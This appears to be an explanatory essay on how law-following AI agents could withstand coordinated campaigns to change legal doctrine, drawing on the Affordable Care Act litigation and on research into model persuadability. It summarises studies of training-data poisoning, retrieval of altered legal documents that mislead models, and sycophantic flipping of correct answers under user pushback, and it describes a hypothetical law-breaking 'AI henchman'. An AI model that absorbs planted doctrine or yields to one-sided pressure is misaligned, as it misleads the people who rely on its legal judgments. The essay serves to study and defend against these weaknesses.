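# Designing AI legal judgment that withstands coordinated campaigns to shift doctrine

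## AI legal judgment and organised efforts to change the law

An AI system makes a legal judgment when it concludes that the law permits, forbids or requires something in a particular situation. People ask chatbots for such judgments, for example on whether a landlord may keep a deposit. Companies and governments also give work to AI agents, systems that carry out whole tasks on a computer, and some of the steps an agent could take will be illegal. An agent built to stay within the law must judge what the law is, which it does from statutes, court decisions and what lawyers write about them. People change all of these, often through coordinated campaigns, and much of what law students now learn as settled law began that way.

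Organised efforts to change the law are difficult to design for. An AI that disregards all of them will eventually apply law that is no longer in force and refuse to do things that have become legal, but if it goes along with all of them, whoever organises best will control its conduct.

### Why an agent would judge the law for itself

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "law-following AI" in *Law-Following AI* for an agent designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means. The agent serves its principal, the person whose instructions it carries out, only within the law. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever that helps the principal and the risk of getting caught looks small. In one scenario, a team of government hacking agents takes control of a candidate's self-driving campaign bus and steers it off a bridge.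 A human officer might refuse that order out of conscience or fear of prison. An AI agent has neither by default, as Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) point out, and lawsuits after the fact do little to deter a government whose officials have immunity. The case for law-following AI is therefore strongest where agents work for the state.

O'Keefe and colleagues give several reasons for developers to have AI agents follow the law rather than try to give them good values. The first is legitimacy. In early 2024, Google's Gemini image generator drew German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, which led to suspicion that a few companies were building their employees' politics into everybody's tools. Law is imperfect too, but they argue that in a republic no other single source of values has a better claim to legitimacy, since elected legislatures make the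 law and independent courts review it. Lawyers also broadly agree that law is found in the constitution, statutes, regulations and case law, while ethics has no comparable list of sources. Finally, legal systems have procedures that authoritatively settle disagreements about what a law means, whereas moral disputes may never be settled.

Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, doubts that this escapes the problem of values. An agent that follows only the letter of the law will look for loopholes, while one that follows the spirit has to work out the purpose behind each rule, which again requires contested moral judgment. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, claim less for law. They call it a lower bound on acceptable conduct, and they list the method of interpretation among the things a designer still has to choose. Hernandez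 Delgado's objection seems weak for easy cases, since no theory of interpretation makes the attack on the bus legal, but strong for the hard cases, which are the ones people campaign about.

O'Keefe and colleagues think an AI agent should sometimes consult a human lawyer, but that doing so at every legal question would slow it down so much that few people would want it. They expect AI to become good enough at legal reasoning to do most of the work alone. The evidence was mixed when they wrote. On a benchmark called LegalBench, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. AI was improving quickly, though. Lawfare reports that GPT-3.5's best grade on law school exams in 2022 was a B, and that by 2025 OpenAI's o3 had earned several A+ grades.

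Before it acts, a law-following agent asks whether the action is likely to be illegal, and refuses if the risk is too high. If its answer to that question changes, its conduct changes too, even though nobody has altered its instructions. Legal skill does not prevent this, because even a brilliant lawyer gives a different answer once the courts do.

O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how the agent should reach its legal conclusions. It could reason from the legal materials by itself, but they worry that it might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and that a readiness to act on them could threaten the stability of the legal order. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which ties it to a human authority. But many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court, and it is unclear what the agent may assume about its own influence on the outcome. It should not count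 an action as legal because it could bribe the judge or persuade the president to grant a pardon. They compare the "Erie guess", a federal court's estimate of how a state's highest court would decide an open question of state law. A federal court could hardly base that estimate on knowing that the swing justice takes bribes.

This restriction keeps out corrupt influence but not lawful influence. If a movement spends five years persuading judges, an accurate prediction of what judges will do must also change. An agent that reasons for itself instead of predicting judges' decisions can be influenced by the briefs, articles and opinions it reads. Researchers have begun to measure how easily a well-made argument changes a model's legal conclusions.

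O'Keefe and colleagues come closest to this problem near the end of their research agenda, where they imagine that a single district judge could change how every law-following AI agent reads the law. The higher stakes would put more pressure on judges. Even if every judge acted in good faith, one judge's eccentric philosophy or mistake would spread much further than it does now. They also ask, but don't answer, whether an agent in a federal agency should be able to refuse a legal interpretation issued by the president. Such interpretations can bind the executive branch and usually come through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

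### Doctrine, precedent and overruling

The US Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states, but those words alone do not settle whether Congress may limit how much wheat a farmer grows for use on his own farm. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court held that it may, because a farmer who grows his own wheat does not buy it on the market. That decision is a precedent, an earlier decision that later courts follow or must explain departing from. Courts build doctrine, the body of rules and tests on a legal question, from many such decisions. After *Wickard*, commerce doctrine gave Congress very broad power until the Court set some outer limits in *Lopez* (1995) and *Morrison* (2000).

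A precedent binds the courts below the one that made it. The Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution binds every other American court, and a federal appeals court's decisions bind the trial courts in its region. A ruling by a single trial judge (a district judge, in the federal system) binds no other judge. Everything else, such as rulings from other regions, dissents and scholarly articles, is persuasive authority, meaning a court may adopt its reasoning or ignore it. Even in a binding decision, only the holding binds, which is the answer the court had to give to decide the case. Other remarks in the decision are called dicta and are only persuasive.

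Overruling is a court's declaration that an earlier precedent is no longer law, as when the Supreme Court in 2022 overruled *Casey*, its 1992 abortion decision. Overruling is easy to see, but often a court leaves the precedent in place and changes what it covers. For example, a judge might write that the old cases were about people who grow wheat, while this one is about people who do nothing. An AI that searches for overruled cases will not find this kind of change.

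### From off the wall to on the wall

Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar at Yale, has an influential account of how a ridiculed legal argument becomes doctrine. He applied it to health insurance in a June 2012 essay for *The Atlantic*, which the law professor Josh Blackman (2012) excerpted in *Balkin*, a post on his blog. An argument is off the wall while most well-trained lawyers think it clearly wrong, and on the wall once they think it at least plausible. It may then become law, especially before sympathetic judges. In his post *AMA*, Balkin explains the metaphor as throwing things at a wall to see what sticks. Most things don't stick, but those that do may dry out and become part of the wall, and then somebody has to scrape them off.

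Advocates first try out many versions of an argument. Law professors and other intellectuals draft and refine the promising ones, but in Balkin's view they cannot get an argument onto the wall by themselves. They often float off-the-wall ideas and win professional credit for being counterintuitive, so other lawyers learn little from one more professor's support. The argument needs backing from people with more at stake or more standing: powerful and well-connected figures, a political movement, and above all a party. Balkin calls the support of the Republican Party and its associated institutions the most important ingredient in the insurance case. American parties take up constitutional claims and help appoint the judges who will hear them. Highsmith (2020) studied two healthcare challenges and identifies four ways parties speed up the process, including supplying the machinery for public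 litigation and signalling to courts how much a challenge matters. Judges then begin to accept the argument, usually in lower courts first.

The order is looser than this suggests. In *Can an "Off the Wall" Procedural Argument (Invalidating Obamacare) Climb the Wall?*, a 2018 post, Michael Dorf writes that activists first made a view of congressional power attractive to conservative jurists, and elite lawyers then turned the activism into a legal argument. Sometimes the Supreme Court seems to accept an off-the-wall argument without this groundwork. *The ACA Case, Off the Wall Arguments, and a Look Back* (2019), a post on the blog Dorf on Law, complains that in *Shelby County*, which gutted part of the Voting Rights Act, the justices adopted an off-the-wall idea about treating states differently by simply asserting it.

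In July 2010, Randy Barnett, a law professor and a leading opponent of the insurance mandate, announced that nobody could call the challenge to it frivolous any more. Balkin (2010), in *Randy Barnett Wants Us to Know that His Commerce Clause Argument*, replied that Barnett was doing more than reporting a fact. In a passage that Blackman (2010) reproduces in *Balkin and Barnett Bouncing Ideas About The Constitution “Off the Wall”*, Balkin called the announcement a "performative utterance", the philosophical term for speech that does what it describes, such as "I promise". Whether an argument counts as serious, or "on the wall", depends on what trained lawyers think of it. When a prominent lawyer declares an argument serious, the declaration slightly changes the fact it describes and makes it easier for the next lawyer to agree, and it becomes true if enough of them do.

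A machine that estimates how plausible an argument is from what lawyers say about it will therefore count the campaign as evidence. In a sense this is correct, because the argument has become more plausible to lawyers, but that does not necessarily make it a better argument. Dorf stresses that an argument can be off the wall and still be good. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed, without hearing oral argument, a claim that bans on same-sex marriage discriminate by sex. After decades of activism, the claim had become a respectable position by the 2010s.

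### The insurance mandate, 2009 to 2012

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health law, required most Americans to have health insurance or make a payment to the tax authority, a requirement known as the "individual mandate". The conservative Heritage Foundation had developed the idea in the 1990s as an alternative to President Clinton's health plan (Balkin, 2012, *Teaching Materials for NFIB v. Sebelius*). Once Democrats adopted it, Republicans in Congress opposed it, first as bad policy and later as unconstitutional. The Act passed along party lines in March 2010, and opponents quickly sued. Most constitutional scholars thought existing precedent gave them little chance of winning.

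Then Republicans won the 2010 elections by a landslide, and the mandate's unconstitutionality became, in Balkin's words, "virtually the official position" of the party. Andrew Koppelman, a law professor who opposed the challenge, noted that two district judges, both Republican appointees, had already accepted that position. But Judge Frank Hull, a Clinton appointee, was later one of the two appeals judges who struck down the mandate in the case brought by Florida and other states, according to an essay from the Cato Institute. By the end of oral argument at the Supreme Court in March 2012, many observers expected the Court to strike it down too.

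Dorf (2014), in *Dorf on Koppelman on Dorf on Koppelman on the Affordable Care Act*, gives an expert's first-hand account of this. He had once thought the challenge to the Act frivolous. After watching the litigation, he still thought it wrong, "just not frivolously wrong". No new precedent had persuaded him on the merits, but his sense of what a reasonable lawyer could say had changed.

Barnett rejected this account. In *So Much For the Commerce Clause Challenge to Individual Mandate Being "Frivolous"*, Barnett (2011) recalled how confidently law professors had dismissed the challenge. In *Balkin “Flips”*, his July 2010 reply to Balkin, he admitted that he and his allies were trying to move certain ideas onto the wall. But a truly off-the-wall challenge, he wrote, would deny that Congress can regulate insurance companies at all. He believed that was the correct reading of the Constitution,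 but nobody was arguing it. The actual challenge, he wrote, accepted current law. The Supreme Court had let Congress regulate or prohibit the conduct of people who chose to engage in economic activity, but had never let it require everyone to engage in such activity. He called this "an entirely conventional legal argument" and added that it was not just his own cause, since the attorneys general of 21 states were making it.

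Barnett has a point about novelty. If Congress had ever used the commerce power this way, the mandate's defenders would have cited the example. But the line between activity and inactivity is hard to draw, as Balkin shows with a motel owner whom the Civil Rights Act of 1964 required to take black guests. The owner was actively running a business, but he was doing nothing with respect to those guests until the law made him act. Whether the mandate extended old doctrine or broke with it depends on how one describes the old cases, and one can't tell from the cases themselves which description to use. Blackman separately objects that Balkin gives no weight to how badly the administration defended what should have been an easy case.

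The Supreme Court decided *NFIB v. Sebelius* in June 2012. It faced three questions about the powers of Congress.

| Power | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce, with the power to pass laws "necessary and proper" to it | Can Congress order people to buy insurance? | No, by five justices to four |
| Taxation | Can Congress tax people who go without insurance? | Yes, by a different five to four |
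| Spending | Can Congress threaten states' existing money for Medicaid, the health programme for the poor, to make them expand it? | No, by seven to two |

Chief Justice Roberts was the only member of both five-justice groups. He treated the payment as a tax partly because it could never exceed the price of insurance and because the tax authority collected it like any other tax. So the mandate survived on a ground that the challengers had dismissed. Barnett had predicted in 2010 that if five justices upheld the mandate, they would not rely on the taxing power, and he had called that theory "off-the-wall". Leading experts on both sides had misjudged the case, Balkin's side on the commerce question and Barnett on the tax question.

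It is unclear what the Court held about the commerce power. When no rationale has a majority, the rule is to look to the narrowest position among the justices who agreed with the result. Four of the five justices who wanted to limit the commerce power dissented from the result, so the rule does not clearly cover them, and Roberts's discussion may be dicta. But a part of his opinion that five justices joined refers in passing to the commerce limit as something the Court "today holds". Balkin asked his students whether lower courts would treat the limit as law anyway, knowing that five justices supported it.

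If the tax authority had used a law-following agent in those years to build the system for collecting the payment, the agent would have gone ahead in early 2010, when most scholars agreed that the mandate was lawful. In spring 2012, the Constitution and the Supreme Court precedents were the same, but an agent that predicted court rulings might well have put the chance of illegality above one half and stopped. The appeals court that had struck down the mandate had authority over only one region. By July the agent would have started work again, for a reason that few people had taken seriously two years earlier.

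### Coordinated campaigns and four design rules

The mandate challenge was a coordinated campaign, meaning an organised effort by connected actors to change what counts as correct law. The term implies no wrongdoing. It covers the movement for same-sex marriage and the gun-rights activism behind the Supreme Court's 2008 Second Amendment decision, and it would also cover a scheme to corrupt the sources that a government's AI agents rely on. The definition does not distinguish legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

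Shifting doctrine does take some effort, though. When a district judge struck down the entire Affordable Care Act in December 2018, Dorf doubted that the reasoning would catch on. It rested on a technical doctrine about when one invalid part of a statute brings down the rest, and he found it hard to imagine a movement forming around that. Conservative lawyers who had backed the first challenge to the Act called the new ruling ridiculous. An argument had to win over human lawyers one by one, and each had their own professional standing and sense of what was absurd. An AI agent without some substitute for these checks could adopt the ruling's reasoning the day it came out.

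Four design rules might supply one:

1. Anchoring: the AI treats as law the precedent that stood without serious dispute among courts at a fixed reference date, and gives later departures from it no weight of their own.
2. Demanding more confidence: while courts disagree about a doctrine, the AI raises its adoption threshold, the probability that a change is legitimate above which it acts on the new doctrine.
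3. Weighting by independence: the AI counts sources according to how separately they reached their conclusion, so that fifty briefs from one network weigh little more than one.
4. Escalation: the AI passes a contested question to a human or a human institution instead of deciding it.

These designs have not been built. Escalation has the clearest basis in earlier work. O'Keefe and colleagues want agents to consult lawyers in some cases, and they quote a suggestion from *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, that military AI could stay out of a genuinely ambiguous constitutional crisis and leave it to the human military. Lawfare describes a related idea, Umang Bhatt and Holli Sargeant's "algorithmic resignation", in which an organisation reduces its use of algorithmic help and lets people decide, for instance when uncertainty is high.

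Existing proposals resemble the other rules less closely. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing agents should go first to a panel of district judges drawn at random from around the country, so that no one judge can steer every agent. This relies on independence among judges and does not address how an agent should weigh the briefs and articles it reads. They would also let an agent run some legal risk, which implies a threshold, but they propose no figure and do not suggest raising the threshold while courts disagree. They list tracking changes in the law among the core tasks of a law-following agent, which an agent anchored to a fixed date would do badly, although their fear of radically unorthodox conclusions might seem to favour anchoring.

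## How a campaign can reach an AI's view of the law

A campaign to change legal doctrine can reach a language model through its training text, through the documents that many systems retrieve when a question is asked, and through arguments that people with a stake in a case put to it directly. These routes are roughly equivalent to a lawyer's time in law school, research on a case, and hearing the other side in court. They differ in how much text a campaign needs and how long the effect lasts.

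### Text learned in training

Developers train a language model by having it predict the next word in a vast number of documents, most of them from the web. These include court opinions, law review articles, press releases, blog posts and text that other AI systems wrote. Each document slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer stops collecting text at some date, and the weights then stay fixed until someone trains the model further.

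The best evidence that organised text can shift a model in training comes from politics rather than law. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched CulturaX, an open collection of web text used for training, for news that the Chinese state scripts or selects for publication. They found 3.1 million Chinese-language documents that shared long passages with this news. These made up 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection, and there were about 41 times as many of them as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

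They then trained Llama 2 13B, an open model, on additional documents. After 6,400 scripted news articles, almost 80% of its answers to Chinese prompts were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. Other state-controlled news about the same events and ordinary Chinese web text had weaker effects. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democratic country.

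Outsiders cannot run this experiment on commercial models, so Waight and colleagues asked the models the same questions in Chinese and in English. Human annotators rated GPT-3.5's Chinese answer as more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. Across 37 other countries, models also favoured the government more when asked in the local language if the country's press was less free. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that the researchers have since used GPT-5.5 to repeat the comparison between countries and found the same pattern.

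Waight and colleagues argue that any large institution could have this kind of influence, including companies and interest groups. They expect the effect to be strongest when the institution produces a lot of text, phrases its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is scarce in training data and mostly confined to one country. A legal movement can produce enough text and keep its phrasing consistent, but the opponents of the insurance mandate wrote in English, and so did their critics. A campaign probably has its best chance on an obscure question that few others have written about, where a few thousand documents could make up most of a model's training data on it. Nobody seems to have measured this for legal doctrine.

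Some organisations already appear to publish text to get it into AI training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes the Pravda network, a pro-Russian operation that published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. The network's main aim was apparently to get into training data, since it did little to attract human readers. In response, the model's developers filter out known propaganda domains and screen Russian-language text especially strictly.

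How firmly a model holds what it learned this way matters as much as whether it learned it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated a claim as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers typically bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The trained models applied such claims in tasks that never mentioned them, such as writing code for a smart oven. They mostly stuck to the claims through four rounds of debate with a second model that pointed out contradictions, often defending them with details from the invented documents. Claims that contradicted basic science, such as a false law of gravity, held up much worse. When the researchers put a claim in the model's instructions instead of its training data, the model used it in tasks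 but often dropped it when challenged.

A legal claim that already sounds plausible should be much easier to implant in a model than one that contradicts the rest of its training data. This resembles Balkin's account of how legal arguments move from "off the wall" to "on the wall". Legal claims may also be easier to implant than scientific ones, because a false law of gravity conflicts with all of physics, while a false statement about settled doctrine conflicts only with what other lawyers have written. Still, Slocum and colleagues trained on a concentrated set of documents about one claim, whereas a campaign's documents would be scattered among billions of others.

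What a model learns in training lasts as long as the model does. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers cannot easily remove the effect of particular training text without damaging the model. The next model may learn the same thing if that text is still online.

The same persistence leads models to give outdated answers when the law changes. Many Norwegian legal rules are figures that change, such as tax rates, and the benchmark in *norregel* (2026) checks whether a model's wrong answer was correct at an earlier date. For case law, *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) reports that even the best models were around 80% accurate at identifying overrulings from 1954 to 2025. They did worse on older cases, which the researchers attribute partly to training data weighted toward recent legal text.

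Models lean towards the more recent law in their training data. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) describes models that applied the newer version of a statute to cases that the older version governed. Ignorance of the rules for choosing between versions does not seem to be the cause, because all the models scored above 80% when asked about those rules directly. If models also lean towards recent case law, a campaign's recent victory would influence them more than it should, at least if it came before the developer stopped collecting text.

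### Documents supplied by retrieval

Retrieval influences a model's answers without changing its weights. The system searches a collection of documents, usually for passages close in meaning to the question, and adds what it finds to the model's input. A new document can therefore affect answers the day it enters the collection, and it stops doing so once somebody removes it. A campaign also needs far fewer documents than it would to influence the model through training, because a single brief can influence every answer for which the search returns it.

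According to *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), retrieving legal documents by closeness in meaning is a weakness because such closeness has little to do with legal authority. A dissent addresses the same question as the majority opinion, often in the same words, and a repealed statute may look much like its replacement. Legal AI without retrieval often invented citations, while legal AI with retrieval tends to cite real documents that are out of date or lack the authority the answer gives them.

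Models do not reliably catch these problems by reading more carefully. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tested whether models could spot false claims about court opinions. Some of the claims confused the majority opinion with a dissent or a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result. Models caught 86% of these on average, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, caught only 77%. They had even more trouble with plausible citations to authorities that did not exist. Confusing a dissent with a holding is particularly serious here because many campaigns first get their arguments into an official document through a dissent.

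Outdated documents can also mislead a model. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment by Ahmed and others in which such documents overturned answers that a model had got right. An explicit statement of when the old evidence stopped applying helped the larger models.

Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, measured how far supplied documents can move a model's answers. They built a benchmark of 1,127 multiple-choice questions, called LEGAL-LINK-EU, from EUR-Lex, the official database of European Union law. Each question concerns a pair of legal acts, one of which changes the effect of the other, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. They tested seven models on the questions with no documents, with the genuine acts, and with altered versions of the acts. The altered versions changed details such as dates and exceptions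 so that the text led to a wrong answer without stating it. The instructions allowed the models to discount material that looked incomplete or misleading.

| Model | No documents | Genuine documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
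| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

The benchmark's questions have four options, so random guessing would get 25% right. Every model except Llama scored below that when given altered documents, so the documents were leading those models to particular wrong answers. On questions about repeals, which are the benchmark's closest equivalent to an overruling, Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 98.8% with genuine documents to 7.1% with altered ones.

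A real search will seldom return only misleading material, so Molfetta and colleagues also varied the share of the context that they altered, using GPT-OSS 20B. Its accuracy was 35.7% when they altered a fifth of the context, and fell steadily to 14.8% when they altered all of it. The model got 53.9% right with no documents, so it did better from memory than with documents that were four-fifths genuine. On medical questions, its accuracy fell less, from 65.2% to 50.5%.

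Molfetta and colleagues conclude that larger models resist misleading authority less well than smaller ones. One of their measures is a "citation sycophancy index", where sycophancy means a model's tendency to agree with whatever its user or its source seems to want. With G for accuracy on genuine documents and A for accuracy on altered ones, the index is

1 − (G − A) / (1 − A),

and a low score means weak resistance. Llama 3.1 8B scores 47% and GPT-OSS 120B scores 9%. But the formula simplifies to (1 − G) / (1 − A), which is the error rate with genuine documents divided by the error rate with altered ones. A model that makes good use of genuine documents will get a low score for that reason alone.

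The plain accuracy scores support the conclusion less strongly. The two GPT-OSS models and Gemini scored lowest with altered documents, but the 20B and 120B versions of GPT-OSS scored almost the same, and Qwen-3 8B did slightly better than the 4B version. Molfetta and colleagues suggest that models trained to reason at length are better at rationalising whatever text they receive. That may be right, but the models differ in too many other ways for this test to show it. The test does show that the larger models had no extra protection.

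These documents were also false, whereas most of what a legal movement publishes is genuine, such as briefs, dissents and articles. A developer can limit retrieval to official sources, but those include the dissents.

### Arguments put to the model

It seems natural to want a campaign to have as little influence as possible through training and retrieval, but judges are supposed to be open to argument. An old legal maxim, *audi alteram partem*, requires a decision-maker to hear the other side. Suttle and Lillis (2026) point out in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that a hearing is worthless if nothing said in it could change the outcome. Hearing both sides also makes a correct decision more likely, because each side raises points the judge might have missed. A judge that cannot be persuaded is therefore a bad judge. It would also keep whatever doctrine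 it started with, so a judge that started out dismissing the sex-discrimination argument for same-sex marriage would still be dismissing it.

Being too easy to persuade is as serious a fault in a judge as being too hard to persuade. A judge who sides with whoever argues best lets the advocates decide the case, and people who cannot afford good advocates will lose. Suttle and Lillis think that how persuadable a judge should be is ultimately a political question about what people expect of a justice system, and that it has no single correct answer.

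Suttle and Lillis tested how the quality of the advocate affects an AI judge's decisions. They used 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the US federal courts of appeals, the Court of Appeal of England and Wales, and the Irish Supreme Court. A dissent shows that competent lawyers disagreed, so the study could not count errors against an agreed right answer. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) acted as advocates and wrote 1,200 arguments in total, each of up to 300 words. Twenty judge configurations then decided the cases in about 24,000 trials, reading one argument for each side from two different advocates. The judges included large and small models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral, with more or less step-by-step reasoning.

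Because the advocates appeared on either side at random, a judge that ignored advocacy would let each of them win about half the time. Persuadability is the distance from that even split. For one pair of advocates,

p₂ = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of wins and n is the number of trials. If one advocate wins 75 trials out of 100 and the other 25, p₂ is 50/200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives the better advocate's win rate. Suttle and Lillis also calculated an average over all pairs of advocates. It ran from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate typically won between 58% and 70% of the time. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to over 90% of trials, depending on the judge. GPT-5.1 was usually the strongest and GPT-4o the weakest.

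A judge with a low score may have formed its own view of the case, or it may be unable to tell a good argument from a bad one and be picking almost at random, so a low score does not necessarily mean the judge is good. Suttle and Lillis separated these two possibilities with two further tests. In the first, they took the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 and reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, which should make no difference in law. In the second, each judge decided the case without arguments and then read only a GPT-5.1 argument for the opposite result, either in a fresh prompt or as a reply to its own decision. The table gives the results for six of the judges.

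| Judge | Strongest advocate beats weakest | Result flips when order is reversed | Changes its answer, fresh prompt | Changes its answer, reply to its own decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro, more reasoning* | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, chat version | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
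| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 82% | 26% | 93% | 69% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

*Gemini 3 Pro in the first column of results and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the others.

GPT-5-nano's low score makes it look like the most independent judge but probably reflects confusion, since its decision flipped in 58% of trials when the order of the arguments changed, and a one-sided argument usually won it over. The large models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have views of their own, since a single argument in a fresh prompt rarely changed their decisions. Even so, reversing the order of the arguments changed the winner in at least 11% of trials for every judge. Some of these changes could be random, but almost all the judges varied considerably less when they decided the same case repeatedly without arguments.

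### What makes an argument win

It would be less worrying if the better advocates won by raising legal points the judge would otherwise have overlooked. Some of their advantage seems to come from this. When Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments the real lawyers had made, the gap between strong and weak advocates narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, though never by a statistically significant amount. They also had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against itself, with only one side given the summary. The side with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, mostly by small margins.

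Two law graduates compared pairs of the same arguments and agreed on only 100 of 180, which shows how subjective the task is. Both graduates and the AI judges rated GPT-5.1 highest, but only the AI judges put GPT-4o last. The AI judges were apparently responding to something the graduates either did not notice or did not care about.

The results most relevant to campaigns concern the number and variety of arguments, since an organised movement can always produce more. The side that made more separate points won more often before 15 of the 20 AI judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only eight of the 20. Five of those eight (GPT-5-nano with medium reasoning and all four Qwen configurations) favoured the side with more points, while three (both Gemini 3 Pro configurations and GPT-5.1 with low reasoning) favoured the side with fewer. A regression analysis found a significant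 effect for 12 judges, mostly in favour of more points. Mixing different types of argument helped slightly with most judges, but the effect was significant for only three.

The type of argument seemed to matter more. Submissions that relied mainly on the text of the law did better than those that relied mainly on its purpose, and submissions that opened with a precedent also did well with most judges. Suttle and Lillis warn against reading this as advice to advocates, because a side that can cite a strong precedent probably has a strong case anyway. But the pattern may still help a campaign over time, because a campaign that wins a favourable ruling in one court can cite it in the next.

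Suttle and Lillis did not test what happens when a model reads the kind of repetition a campaign can achieve, such as fifty briefs that make the same point under different names. Each judge read one submission per side, and the submissions made about four points each on average.

### When only one side is present

A court hears from both parties, but an agent checking whether its own next step is legal will usually hear only from the person who wants the step taken. The one-sided results are therefore the better guide to law-following AI. They vary greatly between models, and the setting can matter as much as the argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answer when the opposing argument came in a fresh prompt, but changed it in 55% of trials when the argument came as a reply to its own decision. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy that comes from training models to be helpful,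 whereas a model hearing from two opposing parties has no single user to please.

Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found a similar effect outside law. They gave eight models (DeepSeek V3, GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 4 Maverick and Scout) multiple-choice questions on subjects from medicine to everyday common sense. They then showed each model another model's reasoning for a different answer, either as a user's rebuttal or in a side-by-side comparison that the model judged. Every model except GPT-4o mini accepted the rival answer more often when it came from a user. Llama 3.3 70B accepted the rival answer in 86.0% of rebuttals but chose the same answers only 56.5% of the time as a judge. For GPT-4.1, the figures were 36.2% and 26.5%.

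A user who asserted what the answer should be without giving reasons prevailed 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 56.1% for a full written rebuttal. Models gave up correct answers in response to these bare assertions 75.7% of the time. Kim and Khashabi advise users who want to correct a model to start a new session and ask it to compare the two answers. Similarly, a law-following agent could have a separate model instance weigh its principal's legal argument against the opposing case.

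Newer models still have a version of the problem. *DLawBench* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models by having them interview simulated clients and write legal memos on 461 disputes drawn from Chinese and US court opinions. GPT-5.5 came first, scoring 0.562 out of 1 for legal reasoning. It covered 84% of the facts that experts had marked as relevant, but treated only 58% of them correctly in its memos. Claude Opus 4.7's figures were 73% and 53%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was close behind. Zhang and colleagues take a wide gap between the two figures as a sign of legal sycophancy, in which a model adopts the client's theory of the case and builds support for it. Ordinary legal mistakes would also widen the gap, so the scores alone cannot show that sycophancy is the cause.

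In one example, a dispute over performance pay, Claude Opus 4.6 covered 95% of the facts and made no unsupported claims, but addressed none of the legal issues the experts had listed. It had accepted the client's theory that the employer had underpaid wages without checking whether the contract promised the bonus. A client's theory can also come from a campaign, and the client may sincerely believe it.

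### From single cases to campaigns

These studies of legal argument and retrieval test one case or one question at a time, but a campaign lasts for years, and its routes into a model can reinforce one another. A brief filed today can turn up in a search tomorrow. If a judge adopts its reasoning, searches can also turn up the opinion, which carries more authority, and both texts may be in the next model's training data. That model might then be more receptive to the next brief. Nobody has measured whether these effects build on each other or level off. The work on Chinese state media comes closest to studying a sustained campaign, but it concerns attitudes to a government and involves no courts.

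A longer experiment would also be harder to score than the short ones. Molfetta and colleagues could count every departure from the correct answer as an error because the EU acts in their benchmark stayed the same while the researchers altered copies of them. During the challenge to the insurance mandate, however, the courts' views of the law were changing. If a model's answers changed with them, the cause could have been either the campaign or a real change in the law. The experimenters would first have to decide which changes in doctrine were legitimate.

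## Telling legitimate legal change from capture, and the cost of each mistake

Legal theorists disagree about what makes something law, so they have no agreed test for when a change in the law is legitimate. A developer who wants an AI to withstand capture still has to choose a test. Capture here means that an interest has gained control of sources or institutions that state the law and should be able to resist such control.

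### Tests of legitimate change

H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system rests on what its officials accept. Judges and other officials share a practice of treating certain sources as law, such as the acts of a legislature, which Hart called the rule of recognition. On this view, a doctrine adopted by a source that officials already recognise is law, whatever its merits and however well funded, secretive or popular the campaign behind it. An AI could apply this test fairly easily, since anyone can see which decisions courts cite and officials obey. But officials may also obey a captured court. Hart conceded that courts sometimes gain acceptance of their authority to settle a fundamental question only after they have settled it.

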